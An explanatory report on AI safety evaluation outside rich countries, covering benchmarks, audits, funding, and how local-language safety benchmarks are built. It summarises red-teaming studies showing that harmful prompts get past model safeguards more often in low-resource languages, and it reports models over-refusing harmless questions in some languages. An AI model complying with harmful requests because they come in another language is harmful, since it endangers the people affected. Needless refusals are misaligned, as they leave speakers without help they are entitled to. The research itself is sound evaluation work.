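# Open benchmarks, reproducible audits and local research capacity for AI safety in underrepresented regions

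## What AI evaluation is and which regions are missing from it

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do and what harm they might cause. A safety evaluation focuses on the harm. The evaluator may ask a chatbot for instructions to build a weapon and see whether it complies, or check whether software that ranks hospital patients by urgency overlooks women more often than men. Governments and companies can use the results to help decide whether to release, buy or restrict a system.

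A few rich countries do most AI evaluation, largely in English. Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia do little of it, although most of the world's people live there. Countries within these underrepresented regions differ greatly. Singapore, for example, is in Southeast Asia and is one of the world's leading evaluators. Many authors write "Global South" instead, but they define it differently. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) uses the term for exactly these four regions. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, uses it for all emerging markets and developing economies, including China and the Middle East.

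### Benchmarks and audits

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and answers users' prompts. Evaluators commonly test models with a safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts or tasks with scoring rules that measures how often a model behaves harmfully. The evaluator sends every prompt to the model. A person or a second language model, called a judge model, scores the answers, and the evaluator reports the share that were harmful. Because the prompts and rules stay the same, the evaluator can compare two models, or one model before and after an update.

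The widely known Bias Benchmark for Question Answering tests for stereotypes about age, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and several other traits, but not caste. Dias points out that evaluators in India have therefore had to rework the benchmark heavily or write new ones.

Many benchmarks in other languages start as translations of English ones. Native-authored prompts are written from the start by speakers of the language, with their own idioms and their own idea of what counts as dangerous. Such prompts are scarcest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few tools, however many people speak them. Models also produce more harmful content in these languages, according to research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Any benchmark can also suffer contamination, which occurs when test items leak into the data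 developers use to train their models. If a model recalls the answers from that data, its score is meaningless.

The evaluator also needs access to the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the provider's service, usually for a fee. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run the model on suitable hardware.

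An audit is a structured, independent examination of one particular AI system, usually one in use, with its own data, staff and population, and it produces documented findings. For example, Robot Laura alerts Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, compared the system's predictions with patient outcomes in 2,874 records from one hospital and found that it underestimated the risk for women aged 18 to 39. A general benchmark could hardly have revealed this error, because it showed only in the records of real patients.

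In a second-party audit, a client or funder of the system commissions the work and cooperates with it. In a third-party audit, the auditors answer to neither the developer nor the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Authors apply these labels loosely. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the Robot Laura audit second-party in their text but third-party in a table, so it is safer to name whoever commissioned the work, in this case the Inter-American Development Bank. In a clearer example of a third-party audit, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used the published method to reconstruct a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta.

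Benchmarks and audits also tend to detect different risks. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a model. Deployment risks include a credit score that excludes informal workers and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A model can pass every test for model risks and still cause such harm. Orembo accepts that model risks are real but argues that most international safety work measures little else.

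### Who does the testing, and who pays

Developers test their own models before release and see more of them than anyone else, because they decide which outsiders get access and in what form. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute found several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic list in the documentation of their 2026 models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart can order a company to act on what it finds. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also object that the institutes study the most advanced models and have no mandate to examine systems already in use. Richer countries have other layers of scrutiny beneath these institutes, which most countries in the four regions lack.

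Companies also sell testing, often under the name AI assurance. Dias defines this as assessing and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. The term covers benchmarks, audits, certificates and red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to elicit harmful behaviour. A 2024 British government study, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, identified 524 firms supplying assurance in the United Kingdom, but only 84 of them specialised in it. The sector employed more than 12,500 people.

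Universities and civil society organisations do much of the limited AI testing in underrepresented regions. Masakhane, a research community spread across Africa, designs benchmarks for African languages. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that several research centres launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi in February 2026. At the launch, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a founding partner, argued that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon, and that local organisations notice risks that laboratory tests miss.

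An institution can take part in an evaluation without having authority over it, and Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests, how it scores the answers and who writes up the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing, data, money and model access the evaluation needs. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a joint exercise in 2025, but the published reports do not show it running any of the models. Adan and colleagues set a demanding standard for calling an evaluation independent. The evaluators must be free to judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier, and able to repeat their tests and keep the work going over time.

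The money in the four regions comes from a fairly short list of funders. They include development banks and agencies, such as the Inter-American Development Bank and GIZ, the German development agency, which worked with Eticas on thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific. Philanthropic foundations give grants, and technology companies give free credits for their own services, as OpenAI did for one of Masakhane's benchmarks. Companies also agree on tests or standards through industry consortia. MLCommons builds shared benchmarks, the Frontier Model Forum brings together developers of the most advanced models, and the GSMA represents mobile operators. The United States government convenes a consortium of about 280 members under NIST, its standards agency. The consortium dropped the word "safety" from its name in May 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new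 name, scope and call for members* describes. It has published no record of its meetings or results.

### Budgets, seats and studies

The best-known figures for the gap in budgets need correcting. Dias gives 2025 allocations of 82 million US dollars for the American safety institute, 65 million for the British, 51 million for the European Union's and 36.5 million for the Canadian. By comparison, initial allocations for trust and safety were roughly 7 million dollars in Brazil and 2 million in India.

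The American figure comes from a budget submission to Congress, which is a request for money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a report on a July 2026 congressional hearing, says the institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received 10 million dollars in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before. A bill then before Congress would give it 20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor thinks it needs closer to 100 million. The Canadian figure appears to be a five-year total. Law360 Canada's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* put the initial budget at 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or about 7 million US dollars a year. Only the British figure has support from a later report. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the funding of the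 American one, or a little under 60 million dollars.

With those corrections, the United Kingdom still spends about thirty times as much as India, but the United States spends only five times as much, and Canada's yearly budget is about the size of Brazil's allocation. This comparison is still rough, because the Indian and Brazilian sums are not institute budgets and Dias gives no period for them.

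India and Brazil both have large budgets for AI but have chosen to spend very little of that money on checking AI systems. India has approved about 1.25 billion dollars for its national AI mission, and the 2 million for trust and safety is about a sixth of one per cent of that. Brazil's plan commits about 4.25 billion dollars through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than half of one per cent of it goes to oversight and governance.

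Membership of the safety institutes' international network is a second measure. The network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that in December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The membership did not change. The same ten appear in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the first meeting, and in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July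 2026). The network has begun to write guidance for evaluators outside it, starting with its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

Kenya is thus the only African member and Singapore the only one from Southeast Asia. Latin America, the Caribbean and South Asia have none. (Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, but the official lists have ten.) India has a safety institute but is not a member. More institutes may follow. Malaysia announced one in July 2026 whose duties include testing and red teaming, as Lowyat.NET reported in *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. Namibia opened a national AI institute in September (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*), though a general AI institute does not necessarily test anything. Eswatini's new standards centre aims, among other things, to reduce dependence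 on external assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

The gap is even wider in the agreements that shape what evaluators look for. In 2024 the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declarations of the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Dias reports that seven countries took part in all seven initiatives, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. That count is now out of date. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) lists Ethiopia among them. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance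 in Geneva the same month. More countries now take part, but this has not settled who writes the tests. Orembo reports that in Geneva a delegate from Pakistan observed that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards, and Costa Rica's science minister noted that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

Countries also often fail to carry out the frameworks they sign up to, and rich countries do poorly at this too. The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI compared 135 countries using data up to September 2025. Where a country had an active framework, researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases overall and 45 per cent in Global South countries, according to Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. This ten-point difference is much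 smaller than the budgets or the membership list would suggest.

Research on AI is skewed in the same way. Reuel and colleagues (2025) mapped who evaluates AI's social impact and, according to Adan and colleagues, found that people and organisations from the Global South were consistently underrepresented, both as evaluators and as subjects. Urman and colleagues (2025) reviewed audits of online platforms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard quote the review as finding that 84 per cent of the studies used Western samples and 65 per cent of the authors worked at Western institutions. Platform audits are a related field, so these percentages do not apply directly to tests of language models, but they suggest that some researchers outside the West also study Western users. If so, adding local researchers does not by itself change who gets studied. Even less has been published on deployed systems, with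 fewer than twenty audits and assessments across the four regions in ten years.

Those who document this absence disagree about its cause. Partnership on AI, in Dias's brief, mainly blames developing countries' lack of the time, infrastructure, money and trained people needed for testing, though it also cites legal and political obstacles. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the Eticas Foundation, respond that capacity follows funded demand, and that in these regions nobody with power over a deployed system has to require an evaluation or pay for one. Adan and colleagues argue that African evaluators contribute languages, data and tasks while others control the computing resources, access to models and often the rules, so more resources on the same terms would leave African evaluators just as dependent.

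## What is missed when models are tested mainly in English

Few people test models in languages such as Hausa or Tamil, which matters largely because tests in English do not reliably predict how a model behaves in them. Developers train and test most safeguards in English, and many have assumed that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will also refuse it in other languages. Strong evidence against this came in 2023, when harmful prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15 per cent of the time in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues. GPT-4 is long out of date, but tests published in 2026 still find large gaps in small open-weight models. Many large hosted models have a small gap, and some do worse in English.

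### Tests in South Asian, African and other languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in twelve South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Urdu and Odia. More than 1.2 billion people speak these twelve languages. The researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religious hatred, political manipulation and false health advice, with 125 harmless questions as a control. Native speakers translated the prompts, making 6,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Half the answers were safe and 18.7 per cent were unsafe.

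The best-known result is that the labels agreed across languages for only 12.8 per cent of prompts. This figure makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because a prompt counts only if every translated version gets the same label. If each of twelve versions had an independent 85 per cent chance of getting the usual label, all twelve would get it only about 14 per cent of the time. Disagreement can also be harmless, since a refusal in Tamil and a safe answer in Hindi get different labels. On a looser measure in the same paper, consistency ranges from 58 per cent for Mistral-7B to 85 per cent for Grok-3.

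The choice of model mattered more than the choice of language. About 1 per cent of Grok-3's answers were unsafe, compared with 2.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 20.7 per cent for GPT-4o Mini and almost half for Qwen1.5, an old and small model. Mistral-7B refused 61.6 per cent of the harmless questions in Punjabi, so it was often useless as well as unsafe. Models refused or gave ambiguous answers more often in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi than in Hindi and Marathi. Part of that difference may come from the set-up. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri capped answers at 200 tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. Some scripts break into more tokens than others, so the cap could cut off more answers in those scripts, and the labelling rules count an incomplete answer as ambiguous.

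*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examines both the answers and the internals of three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Its test set, LoDNA, contains two versions of an English set of harmful questions in each of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. One is a machine translation that native speakers had corrected, and the other uses local phrasing.

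At each layer, a language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. The average list for harmful English prompts differs from the average for harmless ones, and earlier research links this difference to refusing. Oppong and colleagues calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English one it contained. This share is (*e*·*t*)/(*e*·*e*), where *e* is the English difference and *t* is the difference in the other language. A value of 100 per cent would mean that *t* contained all of *e*. The share was below 10 per cent in eleven of the twelve pairs of model and language, and with the corrected translations it was below zero in half of the twelve. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 per cent. Local phrasing had no consistent effect.

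These figures show an association but do not prove that the weak signal causes unsafe answers. The harmless sentences also came from different kinds of text: a general parallel text in Twi, collections of instructions in the other African languages and a safety dataset in English. Some of the measured difference may therefore reflect the kind of text rather than the language, a flaw the paper does not discuss.

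*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on the same harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful prompts in languages with more than 1 per cent of the archive, 78.9 per cent in the middle group, and 43.9 per cent in languages with less than 0.1 per cent (Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala). From the highest group to the lowest, Gemma 2's refusal rate fell from 94.5 to 70.3 per cent and Qwen2.5's from 85.6 to 28.8 per cent.

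Results differ for hosted models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, each in English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The models ran at up to four randomness settings, making 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times. The judge model, GPT-5.2, scored 1.9 million answers and rated between 2.3 and 28.1 per cent unsafe, depending on the configuration.

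A good score in one language, whether English or Bengali, can hide a weakness in another. In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe rate of all ten languages. These included every Grok configuration, and Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of prompts in English but 12.3 per cent in Bengali. They also included every DeepSeek configuration, but DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3 per cent, so the order of the languages means little. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, in line with the older research. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with a second set of prompts, English again had the highest unsafe rate in 22 configurations, out of 53.

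### Why safeguards weaken

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge collection taken mostly from the web. They then train it on preferences, which are judgements about which of two answers is better, and much of its tendency to refuse requests comes from this stage. Many services also use a separate model to filter prompts and answers. English dominates the data for pretraining, preference training and filters, and researchers have proposed a cause of the gap between English and other languages at each point.

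The most basic proposed cause is a shortage of pretraining text. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that preference training improves safety mainly in languages already well represented in pretraining. If so, adding safety examples in a language the model barely handles will achieve little. The refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured fit this explanation, but a language's share of the web is only a rough guide to how well a model handles it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) notes that Swahili is in the lowest group by web share, along with Hausa, but that other researchers class Swahili as a middle-resource language because it has many speakers and more curated data. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels, from "fully ready" to "foundational support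 needed", to describe how prepared African languages are for inclusion in safety benchmarks.

Preference data is also scarce, because people have to write or check it in each language. Translation can supply some of it. In one Hindi study in the review, 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, so a modest budget may be better spent on checking translations than on producing more of them.

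Researchers disagree about what happens to refusal inside a model. Oppong and colleagues conclude that models process the meaning of a harmful prompt in an African language without connecting it to the English refusal signal. Aziz and colleagues found more of that signal. They built a measure of harmfulness from ten high-resource languages and applied it to the others. In most languages, it scored above 0.85 at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it rated harmful prompts in low-resource languages as less harmful overall, so they were less likely to reach the level at which the model refuses.

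The two results are compatible because a weak signal can still rank prompts in the right order. The evidence from Aziz and colleagues is stronger because their prompts match across languages, although only Swahili and Amharic appear in both studies. We can learn little from either study about hosted models, whose internal activity outsiders cannot inspect.

Filters are the easiest part to replace because a local team can build one without retraining the main model. Lemofouet and colleagues report that SEALGuard, built for Southeast Asian languages, blocked harmful prompts 48 per cent more successfully than Llama Guard, an English-centred filter. A filter built for Singapore beat commercial ones across 17 benchmarks, and its builders found that crudely translated training data made it worse. However, another study in the review found that translating a text into English and checking the translation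 works better than multilingual filters for most low-resource languages. An English filter can thus catch much of the harmful text if the translation is sound, though it will probably still miss insults and dangers that English speakers would not recognise.

Local developers can also weaken safeguards by accident. According to research in the same review, retraining a safe model on a new language can make it less safe even when all the new text is harmless. AfriqueQwen, a model trained further on African languages, has had no safety training, and Oppong and colleagues found that it often complied with harmful requests even in English.

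Few tests would catch such failures. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues started from about 1,500 records and described only three benchmarks for African languages. It covered only studies written in English, so it may have missed local work. An earlier review of nearly 300 publications, by Yong and colleagues, found that the gap between English and other languages in safety research was growing.

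### Bad translations, garbled answers and scoring errors

Some of the measured gap may have nothing to do with safeguards. A bad translation can turn a dangerous request into an innocent one or into nonsense. To test this, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a statistical method from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. In their version, the chance of a safe answer is

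σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here θ is how safe the model is in general, and δ adjusts this for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the overall effect of the language is γ, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the total into a probability.

If bad translation caused the extra difficulty, τ should be high where the translations are poor, but translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ. Individual mistakes did matter, as when "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 translated prompts and found noticeable faults in 11 per cent. They also checked 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ, and in 12 of them an idea was foreign to the culture or the request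 no longer sounded threatening. The 1 per cent figure is least reliable for Swahili and Javanese, which had the largest share of unusually difficult prompts, because no native speaker rated the translations into those languages.

Garbled answers are a more serious problem for the studies of small models. Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 misidentified a Twi question as Wolof and replied in French, and that it produced broken script in Amharic. Their main text presents one Mistral answer in Swahili as proof that the model understood a harmful request and complied, but the note beside the example says the model's understanding was limited. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that unstable text in such languages often makes it hard to tell a safety failure from a failure of basic grammar.

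Nonsense answers make a model look unsafe when researchers count refusals, but safe when they count harmful content. The 43.9 per cent refusal rate in Aziz and colleagues' study therefore does not mean that the other 56 per cent of answers were dangerous. Zhang and colleagues scored harmful content and checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it had not understood. Incomprehension accounted for 2.2 per cent of its answers, and correcting for it changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point.

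Scoring errors seem too small to explain the main patterns in the hosted models' results. Zhang and colleagues had two other judge models rescore a sample, and the unsafe rates changed by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, much less than the gap between Grok's English and Bengali results. A change of that size could still alter how the languages rank for a model that is unsafe only 3 per cent of the time.

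### Which models still have a gap

The best evidence that newer models have improved comes from an appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS* by Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), a study by the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute. The study reran MultiJail on 13 models, most from 2025 or later. The original MultiJail study had found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In the rerun, 24.5 per cent of answers were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2 per cent in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

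Models varied widely around that average. For nine of the 13, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, results in the two groups of languages were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points worse in low-resource languages, Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points worse, and EXAONE 3.5, a small Korean model, was 9.4 points worse. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that Oppong and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues also tested, had the largest gap, at 17.4 points. Much of the apparent conflict between the 2026 studies thus comes from their choice of models. Results for the same model also vary between tests. Gemma 2's gap was only 0.7 points here, although its refusals had fallen by 24 points in Aziz and colleagues' test, which used other prompts and languages.

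More than a fifth of the answers in this run were unsafe in both groups of languages, so a small gap between the groups does not mean that a model is safe. Nor does it show that the model serves people equally well. In their main study, Lee and colleagues compared English with Korean, which has far more digital text than most languages of the underrepresented regions. Given short, direct harmful requests, five hosted models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open-weight models complied 6.0 points more often. But models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many as in English. A developer can narrow the gap in harmful answers by making a model more cautious in languages other than English, but speakers of those languages then get less help.

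The models with the largest gaps matter a great deal in underrepresented regions. A university, clinic or small company can run a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters on its own hardware, often without the filters that a hosted service adds. Good results for the leading hosted models are weak evidence that such a system is safe in Hausa or Khmer.

### What "safety" should cover

Most of these studies test whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm. People who think models need testing in more languages disagree about whether evaluators should focus mainly on this.

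One side puts severe misuse first, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, along with loss of control, where operators can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Its best argument is that these harms cross borders and may be irreversible. An engineered disease would reach Lagos and Dhaka as well as London, and places with fewer hospital beds would probably suffer more. Evaluators have to find the danger before release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The results across languages strengthen this argument, because a model that gives dangerous help in one language endangers everyone, including people who do not speak it.

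Severe risks also have local details that outsiders can miss. Lee and colleagues assembled 1,235 tasks on subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and organised crime. They wrote 496 themselves and took the other 739 from an earlier benchmark, FORTRESS. For just over half of the tasks, they made versions that replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones. When the tasks were in English, this change alone lowered the harm scores of all 14 models. A test built around American details therefore gives a poor estimate of how a model handles the same threat in another country.

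The other side prioritises deployment risks in credit scoring, digital identity, welfare and medical translation. Orembo argues that systems in these areas are already hurting people, who often have no choice about using them. Someone whom a digital identity system fails to recognise may lose a food ration and a bank account on the same day. Such harms may involve no malicious user and no request for a model to refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI open-weight model, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A benchmark that counts refusals would not detect this error. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* adds that such benchmarks also miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous assumption.

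This side can also point to the division of labour. If Britain's institute finds that a model helps with biological weapons and the developer fixes the problem, Kenya benefits without paying. Nobody in London has a similar reason to examine a welfare system in Salta, so local evaluators are the only ones likely to do it.

Both positions face good objections. Evaluators in Nairobi or Lima have little influence over the developers of the most advanced models, so their work on loss of control may change nothing. Many welfare and credit systems are not language models, so a better benchmark in Hausa would not help the people they reject. Those systems need audits and regulators with the power to act. A definition of safety that includes every bad automated decision could also draw scarce specialists away from rare but catastrophic risks.

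The disagreement is largely about how to use few people and little money. Both sides want much the same testing in local languages, because a model that handles Hausa badly is a risk both to a patient and to global security. For other work, the argument for a division of labour seems stronger. Developers and the richer institutes benefit directly from checks on safeguards against severe misuse in Khmer or Yoruba, so they have good reason to pay for them. They have much less reason to pay for a check on a local credit score, so a regional evaluator with one small budget would probably do more good there. This conclusion depends on the richer institutes actually testing in those languages, because otherwise the region is exposed to the severe risks as well.

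## How a safety benchmark is built in a local language

Anyone who wants to test a model in Hausa or Hindi usually has to build the test first. That means choosing which harms to cover, recruiting writers, producing prompts, checking them with other speakers, deciding what counts as a bad answer, removing duplicates and documenting the set. Four recent projects did this in very different ways.

The GSMA and Zindi, a platform for data-science contests, built the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark through a public contest. iAfrica reported the contest's launch in March 2026, with a prize pool of $5,000. By the time it closed in April, 320 people had submitted 42,329 prompts meant to make a model misbehave, and the organisers kept 4,216 of them. The benchmark came out on 29 July without scores for any model, as tech.africa reported in *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*.

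In 2024, MLCommons chose Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, from more than 20 applicants, and Tattle wrote roughly 2,000 Hindi prompts for it. Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes six online workshops for 24 experts, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists.

*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapts the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) to India and adds caste, a category the original lacked. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asked people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. Its report, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), covers 54 experts who met in Singapore in November 2024 and 308 people who took part online a month later. Six of the nine countries are in South or Southeast Asia, and the others are China, Japan and South Korea.

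### Choosing the harms

*Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators cannot yet test safety systematically in most low-resource languages, because models understand those languages too poorly. A team could first ask the models a few simple comprehension questions in the local language, then decide whether to continue with the benchmark.

Many teams then start from an existing list of harms. MLCommons' list has twelve categories, and a team that uses it can compare its results with the English ones. But such lists reflect legal and social assumptions. Under sex-related crimes, MLCommons listed assault, harassment, trafficking, prostitution and indecent exposure. Tattle could not simply substitute Indian law, which does not treat marital rape as an offence and defines rape as an act by a man against a woman. So it asked its experts to cover any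 act they thought was or should be a crime in India, and it added acid attacks, caste honour killings and female foeticide.

The choice of harms can decide a benchmark's result. For *Inspect India Evals* (2026), India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology tested five open-weight models on general harmful prompts in English and Indian languages, and all five refused every one. On questions about India's digital identity, payment, translation and lending systems, the same models scored between 20 and 100 per cent. But some of the low scores may reflect too much caution, because models also lose points on the local test for refusing legitimate questions, such as how to enrol for an identity number.

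To set priorities, IMDA asked experts from each country to give examples of bias in nine categories, then vote for the three that mattered most in their country. India's group put caste first and South Korea's chose physical appearance, though neither was among the nine. Vietnam's group chose age, but expected the prejudice to be against young people. To keep the countries comparable, IMDA then merged the answers into four shared categories and a fifth for concerns specific to one country. Race, religion and ethnicity became a single category, although India and Indonesia had ranked religion separately.

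Participants in the African contest had less say. The rules in Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) required every prompt to fit one of the organisers' risk categories, so a participant who knew of a danger outside the list had to put it under one of those categories or leave it out. In the final set, harmful instructions make up 14.5 per cent of the tests, illegal activity 13.0 per cent and unsafe medical advice 7.7 per cent, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*.

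### Recruiting the writers

Prompt writers need to know the harm as well as the language. Tattle looked for people who belonged to or worked with groups that often suffer abuse, or who had worked with perpetrators. Even these experts did not find it easy to turn what they knew into prompts. Some local forms of caste-based sexual violence came up only after long discussion, so in the last workshop Tattle had one group talk while another wrote.

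*The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a way to divide this work on a larger scale. CIP first interviewed civil society groups about what people in fields such as health care and farming might ask a chatbot. Data workers from Karya's network in India then used the answers to build a set of more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages.

A large group of native speakers can still come mostly from one country. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, including an Arabic one created by 110 people from eight countries, about two thirds of whom came from Egypt.

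An open contest gives the organisers even less control over who writes the tests. *Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026), the organisers' announcement on Zindi, reports that the African benchmark covers 18 languages. Press coverage mentions eight, a figure from GSMA's list of the most common ones. Those eight account for 95 per cent of the tests, and Swahili alone for a third. The other ten share at most about 210 tests, an average of 21 each, which is too few to judge a model's safety in any of them with much confidence.

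Writing such prompts is also emotionally draining. Tattle's experts found the workshops on sexual crimes especially hard, partly because all three took place within twelve days. Tattle set money aside for counselling, and some of the experts used it. Any budget for a benchmark on violence or abuse should include counselling.

### Translating, adapting or writing from scratch

Translation is usually the cheapest method. It also keeps the questions the same, so evaluators can compare a model's answers in Hindi and English if the translations are sound. Mustafa and Wu cite a project that began with translation error rates of 71 per cent in Bengali and 36 per cent in Malay. After a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them, the rates fell to 12 and 3 per cent. Translation tools can also fail on dangerous text. During work on a Chinese and English benchmark, ChatGPT refused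 to translate some unsafe material and changed some of the rest.

Even a perfect translation tests for the harms the original authors had in mind. MLCommons showed Tattle a sample of Hindi prompts from another supplier. The Hindi was stiff and formal, and several of the hate prompts concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. The prompts about sexual crimes were more relevant, though they left out many Indian practices and settings.

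Adaptation keeps the design of a foreign test and changes its content. Each BBQ item describes a short scene with people from two groups and asks which of them fits a stereotype. In one version the scene gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that keeps naming the stereotyped group shows bias. Tomar and colleagues dropped BBQ's American templates on race. Of the remaining 200, they removed 16, changed 20 and kept 164 unchanged. They then wrote 139 new ones, including all 25 on caste and 41 on regional prejudice.

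To find stereotypes for the new templates, Tomar and colleagues collected 241 replies to an online form and kept the ideas that at least three people mentioned. They added others from earlier research and dropped any for which they could not find a trustworthy article. This rule helps keep out invented stereotypes, but it also excludes prejudices that nobody has written about.

More than four fifths of those 200 American templates were kept unchanged, so a local benchmark can build on an existing one. Even so, Dias notes that designing and running a test can take several months, and longer if the team has to adapt existing tools.

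Five small open-weight models generally showed more bias on the Indian version than on the original, even in English. On a scale where 0 means no lean towards the stereotype, Llama 3.1's score for disability rose from 0.11 to 0.33. The disability templates all came from the original, 21 unchanged and four with changes, so new Indian stereotypes cannot explain this rise. Tomar and colleagues also added groups, questions and wordings of "unknown", which may account for part of the rise.

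BharatBBQ avoids only some of the problems of translation. It uses examples written in English and machine-translated into seven Indian languages, although the paper notes that many biased expressions are specific to a region. A team writing separately in Tamil and Assamese would probably have produced two different tests.

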